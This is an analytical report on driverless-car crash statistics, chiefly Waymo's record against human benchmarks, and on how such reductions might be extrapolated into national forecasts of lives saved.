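| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent | 841 |

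The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in the San Francisco area, and it varies even more by crash type. The next table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers.

| Crash type | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96 percent |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |
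| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82 percent |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59 percent |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82 percent |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but almost half of Waymo's. Without them, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 89 percent instead of 82. The likely reason is that drivers have much less influence over being hit from behind than over hitting the car in front. The airbag figures are consistent with this. Airbags in Waymo's own cars deployed 95 percent less often than in human-driven cars, while crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82 percent less frequent. This means that in most of Waymo's airbag crashes, only another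 vehicle's airbag deployed.

The IIHS researchers found that in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Still, if false alarms made Waymo's cars brake often enough to cause many extra rear-end collisions, the rate at which they were hit from behind would more likely be above the human rate than below it.

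Jang checked the pattern by comparing the share of crashes that belongs to each type, which requires no mileage data and so made it possible to include all operators. Jang had a language model sort the written accounts of 2,450 incidents into the categories of the federal crash sample, then compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported human crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between a fifth and a little over half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was between a quarter and a half as large. Both differences held under several definitions of a reportable crash. In reasonably severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers the two numbers are equal by definition.

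A comparison of shares cannot show whether driverless cars crash less, because the shares would stay the same if every type of crash doubled. The sorting was also imperfect. The model's crash type agreed with the structured fields in the reports only 74 percent of the time, so Jang took the rear-end result from those fields. The IIHS counts provide a rough check on that result. Waymo's car struck another vehicle in two crashes and was struck in 13, or about 15 striking crashes for every 100 in which it was struck. The two studies share some data but coded it differently.

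### Insurance claims

Researchers can estimate human crash rates from insurance claims as well as police records. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, and Waymo compared liability claims, which people file against the driver or company they hold responsible. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had no bodily injury claims and 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

A later study covered about 25 million miles. According to Waymo, its cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had very roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer claims than the overall population, so the harder benchmark made little difference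 to the result.

Insurance claims do not depend on what drivers tell the police, and insurers have a financial reason to count them properly. Claims also reflect who was responsible for the crash. A robotaxi hit while waiting at a red light will rarely face a successful claim, so its insurance record should look better than its crash record. The crash record is therefore the one to use for forecasting how many crashes will happen, while the insurance record is better evidence of how often the car's own driving causes harm.

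### The IIHS study

The IIHS study is especially useful because Waymo has a commercial interest in all of the results so far except Jang's. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas and years, excluding freeways. Per mile, Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

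The injury result is based on 14 crashes. In another 7, the severity of any injuries is unknown. If someone was hurt in each of those 7, the reduction would be about 72 percent.

Pooling the cities did not distort the comparison, although San Francisco has about a third of Waymo's miles and only 12 percent of the human miles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles in that city gives reductions of about 67 and 80 percent.

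Teoh and colleagues checked their reading of the reports against whether the federal file recorded police involvement. It did for 16 percent of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 68 percent of the reportable ones. They conclude that they probably counted too many crashes against the driverless cars, but the percentages do not quite support this. Applied to all 736 incidents, the percentages give about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. The true number could be lower than 180, because some of the officers may never have filed a report. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion as 159 is to 180, its reduction would be 64 percent.

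Jang's work points to the same weakness. In 46 percent of the crashes where the federal file named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable because the written account never mentioned the police. The companies write these accounts, so people and models coding from them can find only what the companies chose to include.

### San Francisco and Austin

The IIHS study reports a 35 percent reduction in San Francisco for all police-reportable crashes, including those with only property damage, while Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction for injury crashes. The injury crash rates in the IIHS study are 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a 76 percent reduction, which is much closer to Waymo's figure.

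The low figure for all crashes may partly reflect which crashes San Francisco's police record. In the IIHS data, 53 percent of the police-reported human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. Crashes in San Francisco are unlikely to be so much more harmful, so police there probably record fewer minor collisions, which makes human drivers look safer than they are in studies that count every crash. Arizona also requires a report from $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California.

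The rest of the gap comes from the human benchmark. Removing Waymo's correction for underreporting makes the two sets of human injury crash rates directly comparable.

| City | IIHS, per million miles | Waymo without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 |

Two teams working independently estimated nearly the same human crash rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is good evidence that neither made a large mistake there. Their estimates for San Francisco differ by a factor of 3.6. Of the four cities, San Francisco has the lowest rate in the IIHS figures and the highest in Waymo's.

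Location explains part of this difference. The IIHS researchers used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other nearby places, although Waymo's cars drove mainly within San Francisco County during those years. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars mostly drive, but in the study that Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo cite, the human crash rate on those streets was only a little over 30 percent above the county's rate. The remaining difference, a factor of almost 3, must come from differences between the county and its surroundings or from the records themselves. Many Californian crash reports lack coordinates, so the IIHS researchers had to match them by place name and may have missed some. The official mileage for the San Francisco area also rose by more than a quarter in one year, which they suspect may be an error.

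Waymo's benchmark is designed to match the streets where its cars drive, so it is probably more accurate. However, nobody outside the company seems to have explained the whole gap, and San Francisco accounts for more than half of the serious crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Even using the figures least favourable to Waymo from each study, its cars would have 47 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Those figures are Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67, which counts every alleged injury, and the uncorrected IIHS rate of 1.27 for human drivers.

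In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes. The IIHS figure comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so it should not count as evidence in either direction. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent below the human rate, and with three it would have been 55 percent above it. Neither of the two crashes counted as an injury crash. Waymo's figure comes from about 21 million miles, in which its cars had about 11 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 68.

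### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies, which is the most obvious objection to them. The company has partly answered this by publishing its human benchmarks before it had enough miles to use them, which makes it harder to choose a flattering benchmark afterwards. Outsiders can download the list of crashes, as well as the miles and benchmark for each small area, and the main methods have been peer reviewed.

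The mileage comes only from Waymo, so the IIHS researchers had to use it too. Waymo would have to have overstated its distance more than threefold to account for the whole reduction IIHS found, and more than fivefold to account for the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo itself found. That is hard to believe, because Waymo publishes its miles by city and area.

A company could also fail to report crashes. Cruise did not fully report the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and it later reached a consent order with NHTSA over the incomplete reporting. Waymo says that the law requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury and that NHTSA can investigate. An injured person can also go to the police or a lawyer, so injury crashes are much harder to hide than scrapes. Waymo would have to have hidden more than 800 injury crashes for its true rate to match that of human drivers.

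Empty cars are a more serious statistical problem, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and 81 percent of those damaged only property, compared with 55 percent of the crashes in occupied cars. Jang found that unoccupied cars explain about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. The fleet is not getting much fuller. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger.

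Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. Empty cars therefore cannot account for most of the benefit, but they do make the injury figures a poor guide to passenger safety. Injuries avoided because a car was empty still count as a reduction in a forecast of total injuries, though the empty trip may be one that no human driver would have made.

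Waymo's cars are also compared with a human average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that a lower crash rate than this average does not make a vehicle "safe". Regulators who want a machine to match a good driver need a stricter standard. Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers directly, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

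Waymo's crash reduction would be smaller if it were compared with better human drivers. As a rough calculation, if human drivers avoided 30 percent of the expected serious crashes, which is the share of traffic deaths that involve an alcohol-impaired driver, they would have 41 instead of 58. Waymo had 3, so its reduction would be 93 percent instead of 95. Against a driver with half the average injury crash rate, who would be far better than average, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 64 percent. For forecasts, the average driver is close to the right comparison, because the formula depends on what would have happened on the miles that automation takes over. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers might otherwise drive those miles, but Waymo says no comparable public data exist for them.

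The limits on which roads are included matter more for forecasts. Excluding freeways for both driverless vehicles and human drivers makes the comparison fair, but 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas happened on interstates and freeways.

Even on surface streets, the comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers is imperfect. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. Crashes on slower roads are milder, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from where the cars drive rather than how they drive. Waymo weights its own figures by small area, which should remove part of this effect, but the IIHS method doesn't correct for it. Time of day probably has the opposite effect. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes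 happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of the human ones. This may mean that the cars do more of their driving at night, but neither study could adjust for it.

### Early results and other companies

Some earlier findings looked much worse for automated vehicles, but the companies were reporting every contact, while national figures cover only crashes recorded by the police. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) gives 63 crashes in 4.1 million miles for Waymo's test cars between 2015 and 2019. That is 15 per million miles, more than four times the national rate of about 3.3 vehicles in police-recorded crashes per million miles. Jang cites an early review of such company reports from California, which found that most of the crashes were rear-end collisions in which another driver hit the automated car while it was stopped or nearly stopped.

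*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared several groups of vehicles in San Francisco and found rates of 14 to 64 crashes per million miles. Cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. The comparison used about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise, and it counted crashes of every severity.

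A larger 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang describes, matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but crashed about five times as often at dawn and dusk and twice as often when turning. Some of them were cars with driver aids and a person at the wheel, so the result may not apply to driverless fleets. Jang found that crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path are rarer among driverless cars, but the two studies address different questions and Jang does not try to reconcile them. Nobody has followed up the dawn and dusk result with driverless miles, because the mileage data do not include the time of day.

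Companies other than Waymo have public crash records but no public mileage. Scanlon and colleagues knew of no developer besides Waymo that had released both. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) classes such crash reports as a way of noticing safety events, which is weaker evidence than a comparison that accounts for how much the vehicles drove. A company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage than one with a bad record, so Waymo's results are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

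The largest of these gaps concerns Cruise. Its driverless cars had 41 crashes in the IIHS study that a person might have reported, most of them in San Francisco in 2023, before Cruise stopped driverless operation that October. The researchers judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of them, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

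Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 incidents in the same data, of which 10 were possibly reportable. Without the company's mileage, those 10 incidents don't show whether its record is excellent or terrible.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's head of AI made this claim on an earnings call in July. "Notable" is not a category in the federal reports. Even if it meant any crash that the police would record, human drivers at the IIHS rate would average about 1.5 such crashes over that short distance, and would have none about one time in five.

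The federal reports may also be less favorable to Tesla. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026) argues from the reports of November 2026 that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than its miles, and points to five interventions by remote operators. This is also weak evidence, because the analysis is anonymous and the fleet is very small. Tesla's much longer record with its supervised system does not settle the question, because it measures the software together with a person who watches the road and can take over.

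The Chinese fleets are even harder to assess. The American reporting order applies only to crashes on American roads, so it does not cover the cars that Baidu operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. The mass stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026 is a documented failure, but it provides little evidence of how often those cars crash. A forecaster who wants to include China has no published comparison like Waymo's or the IIHS study, and would have to use a safety figure from American streets.

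## Carrying a measured reduction over to a whole country

Waymo's crash record comes from surface streets in five American metropolitan areas, but forecasters usually want a figure for a state or a country. They have to decide how much of the driving automated cars would take over (p in the formula), how much travel the cars would add (v), and whether a reduction found in Phoenix would also hold on an icy rural highway. They can learn a little about v from the fleet's record, but hardly anything about the other two.

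### From a few cities to California and the United States

In early 2024, California's legislature was considering a bill that would have let cities ban automated vehicles. Harger, in *AVs in California Could Have Saved Up to 1,300 Lives*, argued against the bill by estimating how many road deaths more automation would have prevented from 2020 to 2022. Harger took the 85 percent reduction in injury crashes that Waymo had reported over roughly its first 7 million miles and applied it to 1.3, 3.2 and 13 percent of the state's vehicles. This gave estimates of 135, 331 and 1,342 lives saved over the three years.

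The estimate multiplies the roughly 12,150 deaths by 13 percent and by 85 percent, which gives 1,342. Harger had no evidence on deaths, because human drivers would have killed about 0.1 people over 7 million miles, so the estimate uses the 85 percent figure for injuries. It also applies a result from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles to every road in California, and it assumes that 13 percent of vehicles account for 13 percent of crashes.

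The adoption shares came from national scenarios by Steer, the consultancy that later produced Aurora's truck forecast. The fleet in those scenarios did not exist. Waymo drove about half a million driverless miles in the entire country in 2022, according to *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025), a presentation from the US government's renewable energy laboratory.

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin studied Waymo's results for nearly 100 million miles, which included a 91 percent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths. In a December 2025 *New York Times* essay, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Car Crashes Are A Public Health Crisis. Autonomous Cars Are The Cure*, he compared the results to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. He wrote that if the results were indicative of automated vehicles in general, the United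 States might be on the way to eliminating traffic deaths as a leading cause of death.

It is a large assumption that the crash reduction measured for Waymo would hold across the whole country, because most American roads are unlike the streets where Waymo had been driving. By contrast, doctors who stop a drug trial early give the drug to patients like the ones in the trial.

Slotkin also suggested that automating 30 percent of cars might prevent 40 percent of crashes, because automated cars avoid some collisions that human drivers would have caused. This is possible for two-car collisions. If cars collide at random, 51 percent of these collisions would involve at least one automated car (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), and preventing 80 percent of those would remove 41 percent of all two-car collisions. But the same fleet would prevent only 24 percent of single-car crashes (0.3 × 0.8), because there is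 no second car that could avoid the crash. Slotkin's 40 percent holds only if nearly all crashes involve two cars and automated cars perform as well everywhere as they do in Waymo's cities.

### The critics and the replies

Zipper replied to this kind of optimism a month later with two arguments. One was that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer even trip for trip. Henry Liu told him that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on urban streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, while people do much of their driving elsewhere. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by the two fatal crashes its cars had been in, and found a worse rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles.

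Raifman's division is weak evidence, because on the same figures human drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over that distance, and the difference between 1.6 and 2 is well within chance. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* called Zipper's claim "completely wrong" and put the reduction in serious crashes at 80 to 90 percent. The reply is better supported for the streets where Waymo drives, and the IIHS study that came out six months later found 68 percent fewer crashes without relying on Waymo's own benchmark. But IIHS's president, David Harkey, described the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

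Zipper's other argument still holds after the reply, because it already assumes the cars are safer. If they are 20 percent safer than people and total driving grows by 30 percent, crashes rise by 4 percent, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Koopman made the same point to Zipper, saying that civilized countries count car deaths per person, not per mile. But the rise in crashes depends on the 20 percent figure. With the IIHS figure of 68 percent, the same growth in driving would leave crashes 58 percent lower, and with Waymo's 82 percent for injury crashes, they would be 77 percent lower. Zipper's worry therefore applies mostly to places where the cars have no record and might be only 20 percent safer.

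*Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, a 2026 article in The New Republic, bases its criticism mainly on scale and weather. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox together had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis, while the country had 285 million registered vehicles. Waymo had driven most of its miles in places with relatively good driving conditions, and it had just suspended service in San Antonio after a flood swept one of its cars off a road. The article also reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose 36 percent between 2019 and 2023.

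The city totals are weak evidence, as the magazine partly acknowledges by adding that they are not Waymo's fault. It also gives the San Francisco rise as 2.6 percent, but those two counts differ by only 0.4 percent. Young and colleagues count about 7.4 million driverless miles by Waymo in Phoenix from 2019 to 2023, far too few to noticeably change the number of pedestrian deaths.

Waymo drove about 14 million miles in the San Francisco area in the first half of 2025, or perhaps 28 million over the year. Even at the high crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, human drivers would have been in about 126 police-reported injury crashes over 28 million miles. If Waymo's fleet had never crashed and each of its miles had replaced a human-driven one, the city's total would have fallen by 4 or 5 percent. Chance alone commonly moves that annual total by about 2 percent, and changes in policing, weather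 and travel move it further.

### Reweighting

A forecaster can take the critics' point about roads and weather into account by reweighting. This means dividing the country's deaths into groups, by road type, speed, weather and region, and applying to each group only the reduction that somebody has measured there:

national reduction = sum over all groups of (share of deaths in the group) × (share of the group's miles automated) × (reduction in the group)

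Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of deaths happen on roads and in conditions where robotaxis have a safety record, and that the reduction there is 90 percent. The other 60 percent happen where they have no record. Automated vehicles drive 20 percent of the miles in both groups, and total travel does not increase. The last column is based on the 36,640 people who died on US roads in 2025.

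| Reduction assumed where there is no record | National reduction | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 7.2 percent | 2,600 |
| 50 percent | 13.2 percent | 4,800 |
| 90 percent | 18 percent | 6,600 |

The fleet's record gives no basis for choosing between the rows. A forecaster would get the bottom row by multiplying 90 percent by 20 percent, without considering roads. The reduction could also be negative in some conditions. If the cars crashed 20 percent more often than people in snow and on fast rural roads, the national reduction would be 4.8 percent.

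The example assumes that adoption is the same everywhere, which is unlikely because companies put robotaxis where the cars work. Suppose that the places with a record also have 40 percent of the miles, and that the cars never leave them. To reach 20 percent of the nation's miles, the cars would have to drive half of the miles in those places. Deaths would then fall by 18 percent (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9), the same as in the bottom row. The forecaster would not have to assume anything about snow or rural highways, but would have to defend the assumption that half of all city driving will be automated.

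The Fatality Analysis Reporting System, NHTSA's census of fatal crashes, could supply a real figure to replace the 40 percent, since it records the road, speed limit, weather and place of each crash. A similar calculation is already possible for the four urban areas in the IIHS study, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. If automation reduced crashes on the other roads by 68 percent, the reduction across all roads in these areas would be 53 percent if it had no effect on freeways and 64 percent if it halved crashes there.

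Using more groups makes the weights more accurate but leaves less evidence in each group. Four road types, three speed bands, three kinds of weather and four regions make 144 groups, but Waymo has had only about 183 injury crashes and three serious ones to divide among them.

Reductions may also vary within the groups that have a record. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* gives the IIHS reductions as 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. Some of that gap probably comes from how San Francisco's police record crashes, but a national forecast based on one city could be much higher or lower depending on the city chosen. All of these reductions are for crashes or injuries, so applying them to deaths, as the example above does, means extrapolating to more severe outcomes as well as to other roads.

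### How quickly the miles could change hands

Young and colleagues made the most explicit recent attempt to predict when automated vehicles will be adopted. They started from 250,000 robotaxi trips a week in 2025, assumed the number would double every 6, 12 or 18 months, and calculated when it would reach 1, 10 and 50 percent of the 1.1 billion vehicle trips Americans make each day. They then assumed that automated vehicles are 85 percent safer and multiplied by the 2023 death rate.

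| Trips double every | 1 percent of trips | 10 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 12 months | 2034 | 2037 | 2039 |
| 18 months | 2038 | 2043 | 2046 |
| Deaths avoided a year | 348 | 3,478 | 17,388 |

The projected year for reaching 10 percent ranges from 2031 to 2043, depending only on the doubling time. Waymo's recent growth is at the fast end. Its mileage rose from about a million miles a week in February 2025 to about 4 million in the spring of 2026, doubling roughly every eight months.

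Such growth cannot continue for long because it would require too many new vehicles. Waymo had about 3,500 cars in mid-2026, each averaging roughly 26 trips a day. At that rate, 10 percent of American trips would need about 4 million robotaxis and 50 percent would need about 21 million. In the six-month scenario, companies would have to add those 17 million cars between 2031 and 2032, about as many vehicles as Americans buy in a year. Young and colleagues acknowledge that growth slows as a market fills and that nobody knows where it would stop.

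They also treat a share of trips as the same share of miles when estimating deaths. Americans average about 8 miles per trip, while Waymo's passengers in California average about 3.4, according to the totals in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026). Replacing 10 percent of trips with rides that short would replace only about 4 percent of the miles and save about 1,400 lives a year instead of 3,478.

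The New Republic cites a 2025 forecast from S&P Global Mobility that automated vehicles will be 0.5 percent of the US light-vehicle market by 2035, or around 85,000 units. Those numbers imply a market of 17 million, so they must refer to yearly sales, not to all the cars on the road. Robotaxis drive about five times as far in a year as the average registered vehicle, but if companies bought 85,000 a year and kept each for five years, the fleet would still drive less than 1 percent of American miles. That is near the low end of the *JAMA Surgery* scenarios, which go up to 10 percent.

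Cheaper equipment could change this. Slotkin put the cost of Waymo's equipment at $100,000 per car, while The New Republic gives an estimate of $20,000 for the hardware on the newest model.

Privately owned automated cars would spread more slowly, because people keep cars for a long time. The mean age of American vehicles is over twelve years and growing, according to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article. Elvik, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain how this produces an S-shaped curve in *Methods for forecasting the impacts of connected and automated vehicles*, written for LEVITATE, a European Union project on the effects of automated transport. Automated cars start as a small share of new-car sales, that share grows each year, and older cars leave the road only gradually. They also point out that adoption curves usually show ownership rather than use, and new cars are driven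 farther than old ones.

The next table uses invented numbers to show both effects. The automated share of new car sales rises by 10 percentage points a year, from 10 percent in the first year to 100 percent in the tenth. Every car lasts 25 years and is driven twice as far per year in its first ten years as in later ones.

| Years since sales began | Share of cars automated | Share of miles automated |
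|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 | 22 percent | 31 percent |
| 15 | 42 percent | 56 percent |
| 20 | 62 percent | 73 percent |
| 30 | 96 percent | 97 percent |

Even if only automated cars are sold after ten years, they need about fourteen years to account for half of the miles driven. Robotaxi companies can avoid some of this delay because they replace their cars sooner and drive them farther than private owners do. *Regulating Robotaxis* also raises the possibility of kits that convert existing cars, which would shorten the delay for private owners.

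### Whose miles the cars replace

The formula assumes that an automated mile replaces a human-driven mile of average risk. But a robotaxi passenger might otherwise have driven drunk, ridden with a sober professional driver, taken the bus or stayed at home, and the effect on crashes differs in each case.

The table gives rough estimates of injury crashes per million miles of passenger travel. It uses Waymo's rates of 0.67 for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, and it includes the miles that cars drive empty. Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026) reports, from a study by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, and that Uber and Lyft cars in New York drive 0.49. The risks for the careful professional (half the average) and the drunk driver (ten times the average) are invented.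 The bus passenger's risk, a tenth of the average, is loosely based on the transport analyst Todd Litman's finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders.

| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Injury crashes without the robotaxi | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven a car, average driver | 3.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 fewer |
| Driven drunk | 37.7 | 1.1 | 36.6 fewer |
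| Taken Uber or Lyft, average driver | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 fewer |
| Taken Uber or Lyft, careful professional | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 fewer |
| Taken the bus | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 more |
| Not travelled | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 more |

A forecast made without knowing who rides could be badly wrong in either direction, because a few drunk drivers affect the result more than many bus passengers. At these rates, injuries would rise only if there were more than two entirely new trips for each private car trip replaced.

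There is very little evidence on the actual mix. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) reports that Waymo offered no proof that its service gets people out of their own cars. It also reports that total driving in San Francisco has gone up and that, according to the city's congestion report, automated ride-hailing can reasonably be expected to contribute. Slotkin himself warned that the benefit would be far smaller if the cars mainly drew riders from trains and buses.

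In New York, whether Waymos are safer than professional drivers has become a political argument. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) responds to a claim that they are more dangerous than the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller writes that one-third of the statistical case for that claim is the fatal San Francisco crash of January 2025, in which the Waymo was stopped at a red light. Professional drivers are the right comparison if the cars mostly replace them, but a handful of crashes is too few to show which is safer.

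### Empty miles and extra travel

Empty driving is the part of v that someone has measured. Abdelhalim analysed the monthly figures that Waymo must report every quarter to the California Public Utilities Commission. They cover 86.3 million miles and 13.8 million trips from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for about 54 percent of those miles. The share was 36 percent in the first month, rose as the service grew, and has stayed between 55 and 57 percent since mid-2025. The distance cars drive to reach each passenger has fallen, but the distance they drive while waiting for a request has shown no clear trend.

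Waymo says its empty driving is decreasing over time, and its empty miles per trip have fallen from about 5.1 to 2.8. But the empty share of all miles had stopped falling by the end of 2025, partly because the time cars spend waiting did not reduce the miles they drive while waiting. The Hunter College study suggests this share could rise in denser cities. In California the cars spend 58 percent of their empty time parked. If 2,000 robotaxis in New York could park for only 25 percent of their empty time, they would drive about 62,000 more miles a day.

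If a robotaxi replaces an Uber, driving increases by only about 15 percent (1.71 ÷ 1.49). If it replaces a private car, which seldom drives empty, driving increases by 71 percent (v = 0.71). Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes per mile then becomes a 69 percent reduction per trip, and the IIHS study's 68 percent reduction in all police-reportable crashes becomes 45 percent.

Travel would also grow because it would be easier. Elvik and colleagues estimated this growth from studies of road building, which show that new traffic fills most of the added capacity. They assumed that automation lets roads carry more cars and that extra travel uses up 75 percent of that gain, with a range of 50 to 100 percent. With every car automated, they expected 26 percent more traffic in cities and 90 percent more on motorways. The method leaves out extra travel by people who could sleep or work on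 the way and by people who cannot drive today.

### Crashes at each level of adoption

Most forecasts assume that crashes fall in proportion to adoption. Elvik and colleagues instead drew what they call dose-response curves, which show how the number of crashes changes as the share of automated vehicles rises from 0 to 100 percent. They fitted the curves to near-misses in published traffic simulations, one for each type of junction and another for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. To get a result for cities, they combined the curves using the mix of accidents in Oslo, allowed for injuries that involve no car, and multiplied by the growth in traffic.

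The published curve for cities puts crashes 3.8 percent above today's level when 10 percent of cars are automated, and 27 percent below it when all cars are. The early rise seems to come from an arithmetic error. Injuries among people outside cars, in accidents that don't involve a car, are 7 percent of the urban total, and Elvik and colleagues added 7 points to every value on the curve except the starting one. A technology that changed nothing would thus appear to raise crashes from 100 to 107. The simulated values should have been multiplied by 0.93 before the 7 points were added. At 10 percent adoption the simulations gave 94.5, so the combined figure should be 0.93 × 94.5 + 7 = 94.9, instead of 101.5.

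| Share of cars automated | City crashes, as published | City crashes, recalculated | Motorway crashes, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 103.8 | 97 | 89.5 |
| 50 percent | 90.6 | 85 | 70.3 |
| 100 percent | 72.8 | 68 | 13.0 |

All three crash columns include the growth in traffic. Without that growth, the published reduction for cities at full adoption would be 42 percent instead of 27. Crashes in cities end up 7 percent lower in the worst case and 41 percent lower in the best case, and both figures include the same 7 points.

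On city streets, driverless fleets have already done better than the 42 percent reduction, so the 2020 simulations were probably too pessimistic there. On motorways, the curve implies that automated cars crash about 93 percent less often per mile, but no fleet has a published record that could confirm this. Elvik and colleagues thought motorways were easier for automated cars because they have no pedestrians, sharp curves or crossing traffic.

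Their curve for head-on collisions has a different shape. It is theoretical and uses the same random-collision reasoning as Slotkin's 40 percent. If x is the percentage of cars that are automated, and one automated car is enough to prevent the collision, then 100 − 2x + 0.01x² percent of head-on collisions remain. Ten percent adoption therefore prevents 19 percent of them. The shape matters because the country would spend decades at low and middle levels of adoption, and an early drop in collisions would save many more lives over those decades than a late one, even if both curves end at the same point.

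Other drivers may also change how they drive. In a simulator study that Elvik and colleagues describe, people normally left 3.3 to 3.4 seconds to the car in front, but 1.87 seconds when a closely spaced line of automated vehicles was driving in the next lane. Another study found that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Elvik and colleagues considered the effect on crashes too speculative to estimate, though they included a rough allowance for it in the motorway curve.

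A small change in human drivers' crash rate could matter, because they would still drive most of the miles. If automated cars had 20 percent of the miles and human drivers crashed 2 percent more often, that would add 1.6 percent to total crashes, which is more than a fifth of the 7.2 percent reduction in the cautious row of the reweighting example. Human drivers could also crash less often, since an automated car that keeps to the speed limit on a single-lane street slows the drivers behind it.

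### Human drivers are getting safer

The longer adoption takes, the fewer crashes there are left to prevent. Young and colleagues used the 2023 death rate, which gives about 40,900 deaths a year. In 2025 there were 36,640, the fewest since 2019 (de Rugy, 2026, *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*). With the 2025 number, their estimate of lives saved if automated cars made 10 percent of trips falls from 3,478 to about 3,100, with no change in how safe the cars are assumed to be.

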